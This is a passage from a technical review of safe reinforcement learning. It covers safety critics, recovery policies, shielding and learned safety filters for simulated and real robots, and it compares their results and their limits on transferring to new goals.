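Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a critic that would remain useful after its training task. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), needs only the failure label I(s), which indicates, for example, whether the robot has fallen. A run ends as soon as the label is 1.

Pretraining takes place where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation. The agent learns one task with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards randomness, so that the agent tries a wide range of actions, including bad ones. At the same time it trains a critic with the on-policy equation. If the critic learned from all the data, even cautious actions would look dangerous, because the random policies from early in training often followed them with reckless ones. SQRL therefore collects the critic's data with a policy that the critic itself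 constrains:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

This mask removes every action whose score exceeds the threshold ε and rescales the probabilities of the others. For the coin-tossing cart with ε = 0.1, it removes coasting at (9, 1), which scores 1. The controller then always brakes there, so braking at (8, 2) scores 0 instead of 0.5. Coasting at (6, 2) leads to (8, 2), where the mask now leaves only braking, so it also scores 0. One round of masking and re-estimating turns the coin-tosser's critic into the optimal one, provided that the values are exact and the controller takes the least risky action wherever the mask removes every action.

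In practice, however, SQRL's implementation draws the next action from the unmasked policy when it computes the learning target. Srinivasan and colleagues explain in an appendix that the critic initially overestimates risk so much that the mask would have rejected most safe actions. In the cart example, using the unmasked policy would leave the score of braking at (8, 2) at 0.5, so the critic still depends on the task policy from pretraining.

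For the new task, the agent starts from the pretrained policy. At each step it samples several actions, discards those whose risk score Q(s, a) is above ε, and picks one of the rest in proportion to its probability under the task policy. If none are left, it takes the least risky of the sampled actions. The policy's objective also includes a Lagrange term, ν(ε − Q(s, a)), which penalizes actions that score above ε. The multiplier ν grows while the policy keeps proposing such actions and shrinks when it stops. The policy thus learns to propose fewer actions that have to be discarded.

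The paper proves that every policy the agent goes through while learning the new task has a discounted failure probability of at most ε, under four assumptions:

1. The critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action in the agent's experience.
2. Any action that can lead straight into failure does so with a probability above ε.
3. The pretraining data cover the states and actions that come up in the new task.
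4. In every state outside the failure set, some action can lead to another state outside it.

The second assumption rules out the 5% shortcut. If every action that can fail does so more than 10% of the time, the critic gives each one a high score and the mask removes it, so small risks cannot add up. The assumption is false on a slippery floor, where most actions carry a slight risk. The fourth assumption is false for the cart and for many other systems with momentum. At (9, 2), the cart is still on the track, but all its actions send it over the end.

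Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulations. In the simplest, a point robot with noisy movements had to reach a fixed goal, either across a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. The robot fell into the lava only 1% of the time while learning. In another test with stronger noise, it took the long way round when the threshold ε was 0.05 and the bridge when ε was 0.2, so the threshold controls how much risk the agent accepts.

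In the other two simulations, the task changed after pretraining. A four-legged Minitaur robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then at 0.4. With the safety critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the new speed. An agent with the same pretraining but no critic fell about three times as often. A five-fingered robot hand first learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees, then by 135. With the critic, it dropped the cube less often than any of the comparison agents, but the agent without a critic did better at the task.

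Because every method had the same pretraining, pretraining alone does not explain the critic's benefit. The comparison is weaker evidence that the critic transfers to new goals. Srinivasan and colleagues call their critic task-agnostic, but each robot's target task was a faster or harder version of the single task on which its critic had trained. A robot that learned to walk forwards never had to turn, climb or carry anything. The agent also started the new task with its pretrained policy, so the first actions came from the same policy the critic had trained with.

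### What a discount hides

SQRL's learning target multiplies the next step's risk by a safety discount γ, as most learned critics do, so a failure certain to happen n steps from now scores γⁿ instead of 1. Srinivasan and colleagues set γ to 0.7 by default, and to 0.65 for the lava world, with a default threshold of 0.1. At 0.7, a certain failure ten steps away scores about 0.03, and the filter allows the action. The score first exceeds the threshold six steps before the failure, when it is 0.12.

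This matters only when the agent has to react early. The cart falls within two steps of entering any state from which it cannot stop, so a discount of 0.7 does no harm. If a ship needs twenty steps to stop, the same critic raises the alarm about fourteen steps after the collision has become unavoidable.

For an optimal critic in a deterministic system, a lower threshold solves the problem in principle. Safe actions score 0, and if every doomed state leads to failure within H steps, doomed actions score at least γ^H, so any threshold between the two separates them. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) develops this idea with a reward of 1 for each safe step and allows for errors in the learned values. With γ = 0.7 and H = 10, a safe state is worth 3.33 and a doomed one at most 3.24, so if the learned values are off by 0.05, no threshold is sure to work. With γ = 0.99, the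 two values are 100 and about 9.6, a gap much larger than such errors. An on-policy critic may have no such threshold even if it is exact, because a poor policy can fail even after a safe action, which gives that action a positive score too.

Castellano and colleagues use a critic without a discount. It outputs only 0 or 1, and its equation has one useless solution, which labels everything unsafe. They proved that every other solution marks a region where the agent can stay safe forever but that it cannot enter from outside. To steer learning away from the useless solution, they give the critic states they already know are safe. In a small test on a simulated pendulum, their critic did better than a well-known discounted one. A method by So and colleagues starts training with a discount and gradually removes it, because a discounted value lacks the property that their filter needs.

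Both lines of work continued in 2026. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a discounted equation that keeps the meaning of the original safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts safety over a fixed number of steps and adds an explicit safety margin.

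The discount may not be the main cause of late warnings, however. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict when a simulated humanoid robot would lose its balance after a disturbance. On flat ground, a standard discounted critic gave on average 22% of the longest possible warning time, and removing the discount raised this only to 26%. A standard update compares one state with the next, so information about a fall spreads back only one step at a time. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average, and use the worst safety signal along the way. This raised the warning time to nearly 100% of the maximum and cut the share of doomed states that the critic rated safe from 49% to 0.2%.

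The improvement was smaller on a real robot. The warning time rose from 62% to 81% of the maximum when researchers pushed the robot, and from 14% to 74% when they threw balls at it. All of these critics are on-policy. Chen and colleagues trained a walking policy first and then a critic for that policy, so the near-perfect warning times apply only to that policy.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

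Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, dealt with a different weakness. Early in training, a critic has seen few failures and may underestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Their critic errs on the side of caution by design. Each update minimizes

α (E_data[Q] − E_π[Q]) + ½ E_data[(Q − target)²]

The squared term fits the critic to the usual Bellman target. E_π[Q] is the average score of the actions the current policy would choose in the recorded states, and E_data[Q] is the average score of the recorded actions. Minimizing the first term raises the scores of actions the policy favours and lowers those of actions common in the data. The weight α sets how strong this effect is.

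For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target + α (π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)

where β(a | s) is the share of action a in the data for state s. Suppose half the recorded actions in some state are "coast" and half are "brake", the policy now coasts 90% of the time, and α is 0.1. The update adds 0.08 to the score of coasting and takes 0.08 off the score of braking. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate is 0.064 too high, as intended. For a new task policy that brakes 90% of the time, the average is 0.064 too low. The caution thus protects the policy that learned alongside the critic, and for a different policy it can turn into overconfidence.

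In use, the agent samples up to 100 actions and looks for one that scores below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the least risky. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the permitted failure probability χ and the recent failure rate, so the filter becomes stricter after a bad spell. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy may change in one update, and they proved that, with high probability, the updated policy's failure probability is at most

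χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ A/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the amount of overestimation, which lowers the bound. The last term accounts for the error from judging a new policy with the old policy's critic. It grows with δ, the permitted change in the policy, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). It also grows with A, the largest average change in risk, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 1,400 times A. Even if A is only 0.001, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the failure rate. The theory therefore covers small steps from one policy to the next, while a new goal may require a much larger change.

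The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Even with χ set to 0, the agents still failed quite often early in training because the critic was inaccurate at first. The experiments trained each critic together with the policy for one task and did not move any agent to another task.

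Overestimating risk also makes a filter less permissive, and some later work tries to avoid it. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains two critics for the task policy and uses the lower of their estimates in the learning target to prevent overestimation.

### A new task policy behind an old filter

Researchers disagree about whether to separate the critic from the task policy. Rao and colleagues keep them together because a separate filter can cause chattering. Their method learns a joint value, in which the current policy's safety value sets a ceiling on the task value, and it updates the safety value faster to keep up with the changing policy. In tests on simulated control tasks, the trained policies had almost no violations. But the critic describes what is safe for a policy that pursues one reward, so a new reward requires further training of both the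 critic and the policy.

*FAITH*, by contrast, approximates the optimal critic and uses margins instead of probabilities. Searching for the least risky action at every step is impractical for a robot with many joints, so a second network, the backup actor, learns to supply that action. A simulated humanoid with 29 joints stayed out of protected zones in 99.95% of walking runs with the filter, compared with 80.37% for a policy without a filter, and kept 97% of the reward.

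The same paper tests premise 3 directly by freezing a finished filter and training a new task policy behind it from scratch. On a simple task where the reward drew a moving point out of its safe zone, the new policy was safe in 99.98% of runs, against 100% for the original policy, which had been trained together with the filter. Their returns were almost the same. On the Circle task from Safety Gymnasium, both policies were safe in every run, and the new policy's average return was slightly lower, at 18.5 against 19.2. Both policies were trained on the same reward, so the test did not cover a change of goal.

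A further experiment in the paper suggests that, for this to work, the critic's training data must include the safe behaviour it assumes. Normally, the backup actor provides these data by sometimes taking control during training. When the researchers replaced those runs with ordinary runs of the filtered task policy, the safety rate fell from 100% to 97.7% on the Circle task. On the simpler task it fell to 84% on average, with large differences between training runs.

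## Recovery policies and filters that take over

A filter that stays on protects the agent only if the filter has a safe action to substitute. The cart always has one, because braking works from every state in its safe set. A robot hand holding a wineglass by its fingertips has no obvious safe action, so it has to learn a recovery policy. Premise 5, that the agent can return to safety from every state the filter lets it enter, then depends on how well that policy works and how early it takes control.

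### Recovery RL, step by step

The method of Thananjeyan and colleagues begins with recordings that show ways of failing and need not include any successes. For navigation tasks, they placed a robot in various parts of the environment and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task in which a gripper must lift a red block without toppling any blocks, they guided the gripper to the red block and added noise to its movements when it got close. This produced 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained a violation.

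A risk critic learns from these recordings with the same discounted on-policy equation as SQRL. It assumes that the agent follows the combined policy, in which the recovery policy takes over from the task policy when necessary. The recovery policy learns to pick actions that the critic gives a low score. Thananjeyan and colleagues built one version as a network that outputs such an action directly, and another as a planner that simulates several steps with a learned dynamics model and picks the actions with the lowest total risk.

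Only then does the task policy start to learn. At each step it proposes an action a, and the system executes

a if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and the recovery policy's action otherwise.

The task policy has to learn from steps on which the recovery policy chose the action. If the record contained only the executed action, the task policy would not learn what its own proposal leads to and might keep proposing it. The method therefore stores the proposed action with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced, much as Alshiekh and colleagues did with their shields. For example, if the task policy proposes to accelerate at (6, 2) and the recovery policy brakes, the method records that accelerating there leads to (7, 1). Coasting leads to (8, 2), so a task policy whose goal is cell 9 learns to propose coasting instead. The critic and the recovery policy also keep learning, but from the executed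 actions.

In the block task, the agent rarely succeeded without this relabelling. It also did much worse without the recorded failures, although 1,000 recorded steps worked well enough in place of 20,000.

### How well it worked, and for which goals

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. They measured the ratio of successes to violations, adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The other methods with a safety critic, including SQRL, trained it in the same way on the same recordings, so the advantage probably comes from the separate recovery policy. In the two block tasks, however, the version with a planner did far better than the one with a network, perhaps because planning makes up for errors in the critic.

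They also tested the method on a da Vinci surgical research robot. Guided only by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Over three runs, the method's ratio was about three times that of the better of two comparison methods.

No experiment reused a trained recovery policy for a new goal; each task had its own recordings, critic and recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that recordings from other tasks would also work, but they collected theirs for each environment they tested. The closest test of transfer was a version of the block task in which the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after the recordings. Performance fell only moderately, although neither had been trained on data from the task policy. However, the recordings showed a gripper approaching the same red block, so the goal was hardly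 new.

### Alarms that come too late

When Recovery RL fails, the recovery policy is often already in control:

| Task | Network as recovery policy | Planner as recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% of violations | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting the red block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting it beside a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

On the surgical robot, the critic did not detect the danger at all. In the ordinary maze and the simpler block task, it usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the accident. These results don't show whether the recovery policy was poor or was good but took over too late.

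The maze settings suggest that late warnings are part of the explanation. With a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, even an exact critic would exceed the threshold only two steps before a certain collision. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a discount spreads the learned risk over so much of the maze that safe and unsafe states are hard to tell apart.

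### Checking the way back first

Another solution is to test the backup policy before the agent needs it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the designer supplies this policy and a set of invariant states, from which the policy keeps the agent safe forever. Before the agent takes a proposed action, the shield simulates the backup policy from the state the action would lead to. If the simulation reaches an invariant state within N steps without a failure, that starting state is recoverable and the agent may take the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes control.

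For the cart, the backup policy is to brake, and the invariant states are those where the cart is at rest on the track. Suppose the cart is at (6, 2) and N is 2. Coasting leads to (8, 2), from which two braking steps bring the cart to rest at (9, 0), so the shield allows it. The shield blocks accelerating because that would make a fall unavoidable. If N were 1, the simulation from (8, 2) would stop at (9, 1) with the cart still moving, so the shield would block coasting too. The shield remains safe with a shorter simulation, but it may block more safe actions.

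This makes premise 5 true by construction. The agent starts in a recoverable state and enters only recoverable states, so if the shield rejects the next proposal, the recovery it has already simulated is still available. The proof does not depend on the task policy, so a new goal cannot invalidate it. But the shield needs an accurate simulator and a backup policy that works. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), the backup is a recovery policy that brings the system close to an equilibrium and a feedback controller that holds it there.

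*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the simulator with a model learned from the agent's experience. A Gaussian process predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The shield allows a proposed action if, allowing for this uncertainty, the backup policy would return the system to the invariant set with probability at least 1 − ε_t. The probability of failure over a run is at most the sum of the tolerances ε_t. Limiting the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps therefore leaves an average tolerance of 0.00001 per step.

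This guarantee holds for any task policy, but it requires a calibrated model, and the backup policy and invariant set must be known in advance. A new goal may take the agent to places where the model has little data and its uncertainty is larger. A well-calibrated shield should then become more restrictive rather than less safe.

A hand-designed backup policy may be able to recover from only a few states. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) trains a neural network as an additional backup policy. The filter counts a state as recoverable only if a simulation shows that one of the backup policies succeeds from there, so a badly trained network adds few recoverable states but causes no accidents. On a simulated inverted pendulum, training enlarged the region that the agent could safely explore, and no safety violations occurred. The method requires known dynamics.

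### Recovery that undoes progress

A recovery policy that works perfectly can still keep the agent from its goal. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot towards the target, the recovery policy drives it away from the obstacle, and the robot moves back and forth at the edge of the danger zone. They saw robots get stuck like this even after training had converged. If the obstacle is behind the robot instead, both policies drive it towards the target, so whether the recovery policy helps or hinders the task depends on where the goal is relative to the obstacle.

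Their method trains a safety critic and a recovery policy without any task reward. A robot moves at random while the critic learns how often this leads to collisions, and the recovery policy then learns to minimize the critic's score. Afterwards, a task policy learns to reach random targets from random starting points, with the recovery policy ready to take over. The same recovery policy thus worked for many goals and with a task policy that played no part in its training. The average ratio of reward to violations during training was 2.56, compared with 1.32 for an unprotected learner. Some violations remained, and the method was not compared with a recovery policy trained for particular targets, so it is hard to tell how much better such a policy would have done.

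To reduce this chattering, Wang and colleagues add a term to the task reward:

b(s, a) = α f(Q(s, a)) ⟨a, a_rec⟩

The dot product ⟨a, a_rec⟩ is positive when the proposed action points the same way as the recovery action and negative when it points the opposite way. The function f grows from near 0 to 1 as the risk rises, so the term has little effect far from danger. The term raised the average ratio only slightly, to 2.67. Its effect was clearer with the recovery policy switched off after training. The violation cost was 8.0 for a task policy trained without the term and 4.3 or 5.8 for one trained with it, depending on the form of f, while the reward fell slightly. A policy trained without any protection had a violation cost of 15.8. In most of Könighofer and colleagues' Snake experiments, training behind a shield had the opposite effect.

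Wang and colleagues also tried a critic that evaluates the recovery policy itself. The random policy's critic led to more reward and fewer violations, although the recovery policy's critic should in theory be better because it assumes safer behaviour. The random policy's critic gave estimates that fell evenly with distance from an obstacle, whereas the other critic's were patchy. For a learned filter, a pessimistic estimate that varies smoothly can be more useful than a poor approximation of the optimal one.

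Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much progress a backup policy costs. Whenever it takes over in a state s, they compare the best achievable return with the return from one backup action followed by optimal behaviour:

V*(s) − Q*(s, π_backup(s))

The recovery regret is the average of this difference over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. The difference counts as 0 where the backup policy does not intervene. For the cart at (6, 2), the difference depends on the goal. If the goal is cell 7, braking is the best action, so the difference is 0. If the goal is cell 9, the cart can stop there in three steps by coasting first, but needs four if it brakes first. With γ = 0.9, the difference is then 0.9² − 0.9³, or about 0.08.

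One improvement on plain model predictive shielding adds a planner that searches a few steps ahead for the actions with the highest task return, using the task policy's value estimate for later steps. Its plans may pass only through states from which the ordinary backup policy could still recover. This lets a vehicle steer around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. On 13 benchmarks, this shield intervened 76% less often than the plain version, and returns were 29% higher. The method assumes a deterministic system that the planner can simulate, and the computation required grows exponentially with search depth.

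The goal affects which safe action the planner chooses, but not which states count as recoverable. If the goal changed and the planner still used the old value estimate, its detours might be poor but would still be safe.

### A frozen policy with many goals

A goal-conditioned policy can pursue a new goal without retraining. A filter that works for that policy's new goals has transferred across goals, but it may still fail when paired with a different task policy, even one that pursues the same goals. A large experiment on a real robot hand tested transfer across goals but not across policies.

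Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a hand with 16 joints to move an object to any requested position and orientation within reach of the fingers. The objects were a knife, a lightbulb, a rubber duck and a wineglass, each with its own policy. Failure means dropping the object. The researchers froze each finished policy and trained a residual filter on top of it. A residual filter does not switch between two policies. It adds a correction δ to every proposed action, and for each step before a drop it receives the reward

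r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/n)

where n = 16 is the number of joints and w sets the price of a correction. With w = 0.5, correcting every joint by a fifth of the action limit lowers the reward from 1 to 0.98. A drop ends the run and forfeits all later rewards, so small corrections are worthwhile if they prevent one.

Neither the filter nor the critic used to train it receives the goal. The filter does receive the frozen policy's proposed action, which depends on the goal, so it gets some information about the goal indirectly.

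In the main test, Chuang and colleagues ran two versions of the policy, each with and without its filter. One version received the object's position from motion-capture cameras, and the other had only a depth camera on the wrist. All four combinations attempted the same sequences of goals, with 1,200 attempts each. Each run had 50 goals and lasted 500 seconds.

| | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Depth camera, no filter | Depth camera, filter |
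|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |
| Goals reached within 2 cm and 0.4 radians | 95.2% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Goals reached within 1 cm and 0.2 radians | 75.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| Average time to first drop (500 s if none) | 334 s | 465 s | 228 s | 354 s |

With motion capture, the filter reduced drops for all four objects. With the depth camera, it reduced drops from 51 to 40 for the wineglass and from 37 to 6 for the other three objects combined. Chuang and colleagues attribute the wineglass result to the camera, because the depth policy often misjudged how the glass was lying in the hand. However, the policy's estimates of the knife's orientation were about as bad, and the filter still reduced the knife's drops from 22 to 4.

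The new goals came from a separate set of 100,000 computer-generated grasps, generated by the same procedure as the training set but sharing no grasps with it. Chuang and colleagues also tested harder goals from a larger region, about half or more of which lay outside the original one. With the palm facing down, the policy reached 28 to 42 of 50 goals per object without the filter and 19 to 39 with it. The wineglass fell twice in each condition and the other objects never fell, so the filter reduced performance without a visible gain in safety. One explanation is that the task policy had already been trained with a penalty for drops, so it tended to avoid them even with unfamiliar goals.

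In tasks further from the training conditions, the results were mixed. When an arm swung the hand around, the hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without. In three trials, however, the filter stopped a lightbulb that should have kept turning. When the hand had to pick up a rubber duck and set it upright, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with the filter and 7 without.

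### What a filter learns from one policy

Chuang and colleagues also compared the residual filter with two reachability-based filters in simulation, using the rubber duck. One switches to a fallback policy when its critic predicts a drop. The other considers only actions that keep a set fraction of the best available safety value, and executes the one closest to the proposed action.

| Filter | Goals on which the duck fell | Goals reached within 2 cm and 0.4 radians |
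|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 92.1% |
| Residual | 4.5% | 91.3% |
| Closest sufficiently safe action | 4.8% | 82.0% |
| Switch to fallback | 8.2% | 79.3% |

At its strictest setting, the filter that searches for the closest safe action reduced drops to 0.5%, but the hand then reached fewer than 10% of its goals. A likely reason the residual filter did better is that drops are hard to predict. An object that seems firmly held can slip after a barely visible change in finger movement. A reachability filter has to detect the dangerous action in advance, while the residual filter adjusts every action slightly.

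The ranking could be different for transfer to another task policy. The reachability critic approximates the optimal safety critic, which does not depend on the task policy, whereas the residual filter learns what keeps one particular policy from dropping things. Suppose the cart's frozen policy always brakes in time. A residual filter trained on top of it gets the most reward by correcting nothing, so it may also do nothing when a new policy coasts at (8, 2). Chuang and colleagues add random noise to the proposed actions during training, which exposes the filter to some other actions. But a different policy can deviate in the same direction for many steps, which random noise rarely does.

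They did not test either type of filter with a second policy, and they describe their own as specific to one object and one task policy. The frozen filter in *FAITH* passed a test with a new task policy but the same reward.

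## Goal-conditioned learning under a fixed constraint

The robot hand in the previous section learned to reach its goals before it received its filter. An agent that must avoid accidents while learning to reach its goals needs protection earlier. If all the goals share one failure set, premise 1 holds by construction, but the designer still has to choose whether to train the safety component before the agent learns to reach the goals, at the same time, or as part of the same policy.

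### One cost for every goal

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, state the problem as a constrained decision process with a goal g added. The policy chooses each action from the state and the goal, and it should

maximize E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t, g)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ l

The reward r is 1 if the state is close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. The cost c marks violations, and l is the limit on their expected total. The cost does not depend on the goal.

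The expected total cost still depends on the goal, because the goal affects what the policy does next. Suppose a half-trained cart policy handles near goals well but brakes too late for cell 9. At (4, 2), coasting takes the cart to (6, 2). If the goal is cell 7, the policy brakes twice and stops there. If the goal is cell 9, it coasts to (8, 2), coasts again and falls. An on-policy safety critic must therefore score coasting at (4, 2) as 0 for cell 7 and 1 for cell 9, while the optimal safety critic scores it 0 for both.

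The limit is also a problem because it applies to an average over goals. With ten equally common goals and a limit of 0.1 failures per run, a policy could fail every time on one goal and still meet the limit if it never failed on the other nine. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) object in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* that each goal is a separate task, so a single limit does not suit them all. They use the limit only to set a penalty, and warn that if it is too strict, the policy concentrates on safety instead of reaching goals.

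One solution is a cost critic that takes the goal as input and so estimates the cost of a whole trip. A planner uses these estimates to choose a route through intermediate points. On the hardest two-dimensional navigation problems tested, a single agent's average cost was 3.98 with an unconstrained policy, 4.19 with a constrained one, and 3.09 with planning, although costs varied widely between runs. A follow-up, *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025), gives the planner a bound on total risk. The agents make wide detours around the danger when the bound is strict and cut through it when the bound is looser.

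### Turning failed attempts into successes

At first, an agent rarely reaches the goal it was given, so it learns almost nothing from a reward given only for success. Hindsight Experience Replay makes failed attempts useful by relabelling them with goals they did reach. If the cart was supposed to stop at cell 9 but stopped at cell 4, the run becomes a successful example for cell 4. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that this is legitimate because the commanded goal does not affect the dynamics. The usual method also needs a rule for determining which goal a state achieves.

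Costs don't need relabelling, because a fall on the way to cell 9 is a fall under any goal. But relabelling goals can make risky actions look good in stochastic systems. Suppose a shortcut past a pit works nine times out of ten. The runs that get across become successes for goals on the far side, while the runs that end in the pit produce no such examples, so the shortcut looks more reliable than it is. *USHER* (2022) corrects for this kind of bias, which doesn't arise in deterministic systems.

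### A safety policy that never sees a goal

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues provide the most direct test of a goal-free safety component. They first train a safety policy in a simulator that can start episodes from any state. In the cart-pole task, this policy earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the pole is nearly upright and the cart and pole are almost still. They then freeze the policy and its critics and train a second policy to reach goals, while a switch passes control between the two policies.

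The first of the switch's two risk measures is the number of steps T the safety policy would need to get back to the calm region. If the policy then stays there, its discounted return is γ^T/(1 − γ), so T can be calculated from the critic's estimate of the return. With γ = 0.99, a return of 74 corresponds to 30 steps and a return of 49.5 to 70 steps.

The true number of steps to recover from a doomed state is infinite, but a neural network's output changes smoothly between neighboring states, so it may predict a moderate number for a doomed state next to a safe one. The switch therefore also uses a second measure, the worst value that a constraint function will reach under the safety policy. This function is −1 in the middle of the permitted range and 0 at its edge. If the predicted worst value is above −0.1, the switch treats the state as if recovery would take the full 500 steps of a run.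 For both measures, the critics estimate a distribution of outcomes, and the switch uses the average of the worst tenth.

On the cart-pole, the safety policy takes over when even its own next action would put the system more than 70 steps from the calm region. The goal policy regains control once its proposed action would put the system fewer than 30 steps away. While the goal policy is in control, the switch doesn't check its proposed actions, so the 70-step threshold has to leave enough room for a bad action.

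Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained the goal policy 12 times on the cart-pole, for 500,000 steps each, and 9 times on the drone, for a million steps each. Leaving the permitted area or tilting too far counted as a mistake. The worst cart-pole run had 27 mistakes and the worst drone run had 7, far fewer than an unprotected learner made, and some runs had none. But on the cart-pole, the protected agent reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the unprotected one. On the drone, the two agents reached almost the same share of their goals, though the protected agent's results varied more.

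These results support transfer more directly than most in this literature. The safety policy trained without goals, then protected a different policy that started out random, kept changing, and pursued goals across most of the available space. But the mistake counts exclude any failures during the at least two million steps of safety training, and the dynamics were the same in both phases.

The failures on the cart-pole all happened with the safety policy already in control, so the switch had triggered, but too late. In a typical failure, the critics, which had learned from the same data but started from different random values, disagreed strongly just before the accident. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety policy had little training in the states the goal policy had reached while pursuing its goal. Results also differed between safety policies. One led to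 no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another led to more than 25 in a single run.

The best threshold settings did not carry over between the two systems either. On the cart-pole, setting both thresholds to 30 steps prevented every mistake but left most goals out of reach, while setting both to 70 led to many mistakes. The best compromise was to set one to 70 and the other to 30. On the drone, a similar gap between the thresholds made the system less stable, and equal thresholds were safest.

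### Two policies from one set of recordings

Cao and colleagues study a harder case, where the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and can't practise. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm must reach a point, or push, slide or pick up an object, with an obstacle in the way. The obstacle's position changes from run to run, and the policy receives it as part of the state. Their method, Recovery-based Supervised Learning (RbSL), follows Recovery RL in using a cost critic to switch between a goal policy and a recovery policy.

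The goal policy learns mainly by imitation. The method relabels recorded runs, using states they later reached as new goals, except for runs that end in the forbidden region. It then gives more weight to actions that reached the new goal quickly and to those that a critic rates highly.

The recovery policy learns only from runs that reached their goal but entered the forbidden region on the way. The step where a run leaves the region shows how to get out, so the method sets that step's cost to zero.

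RbSL's cost critic and recovery policy both take the goal as input, unlike the frozen safety policy on the cart-pole. The recovery policy can therefore learn to go around an obstacle towards the goal instead of just backing away, which avoids the stalemate that Wang and colleagues saw between task and recovery policies. However, this makes the safety component depend on which goals the recordings cover.

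RbSL reached an average of 72.6% of its goals across four tasks and several mixtures of expert and random recordings. Its average cost was 1.216 per run, below the limit of 1.5. Among four comparison methods, the highest average success rate was 64.9% and the lowest average cost was 2.049. In the sliding task with 90% random recordings, however, RbSL exceeded the limit with a cost of 1.75 and reached only 24.3% of its goals.

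In a simulation of a Panda arm, RbSL succeeded in 96.7% of runs at a cost of 0.978. The unprotected imitation method on which its goal policy builds succeeded in 78.3% at a cost of 1.493. Safety and success improved together here, whereas on the cart-pole, protection had made the agent miss goals.

Li and Zitnik (2025) offer an explanation in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*. Cao and colleagues' obstacles were solid, so an arm that drove into one got stuck and missed its goal. Every recorded success therefore went around the obstacle. Li and Zitnik repeated the reaching task with a box that the arm could pass through, using only random recordings. RbSL reached 99% of its goals but spent 36% of its steps inside the box. A single policy trained with a Lagrange penalty on cost reached 95% and spent 1% of its steps there. Cao and colleagues had also used only random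 recordings for one version of the reaching task, so the solid obstacle probably accounts for much of their success. It would be wrong to expect the same protection where the agent can reach its goal by a dangerous route.

### Survival as part of a goal's value

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, train a single policy to reach goals and stay safe, with no recovery policy or cost function. The only safety signal is that a run ends when the robot fails. Their method, Safe-CRL, corrects an error in contrastive reinforcement learning. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a critic to distinguish goals that a run reached after an action from goals taken from other runs, and the policy then favours actions for which the critic scores the commanded goal highly. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, had improved this approach by a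 factor of 2 to 50 by using much deeper networks, and Safe-CRL uses their version as its baseline.

To see the error, pick a random number of steps H, where H = h has probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), so that the near future counts more. The value of an action for goal g is the probability that the robot is at g after H steps and has not failed by then:

Q_g(s, a) = P(at g after H steps and no failure by then)

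By the definition of conditional probability, this is a product of two factors:

Q_g(s, a) = Z(s, a) · p(g | s, a)

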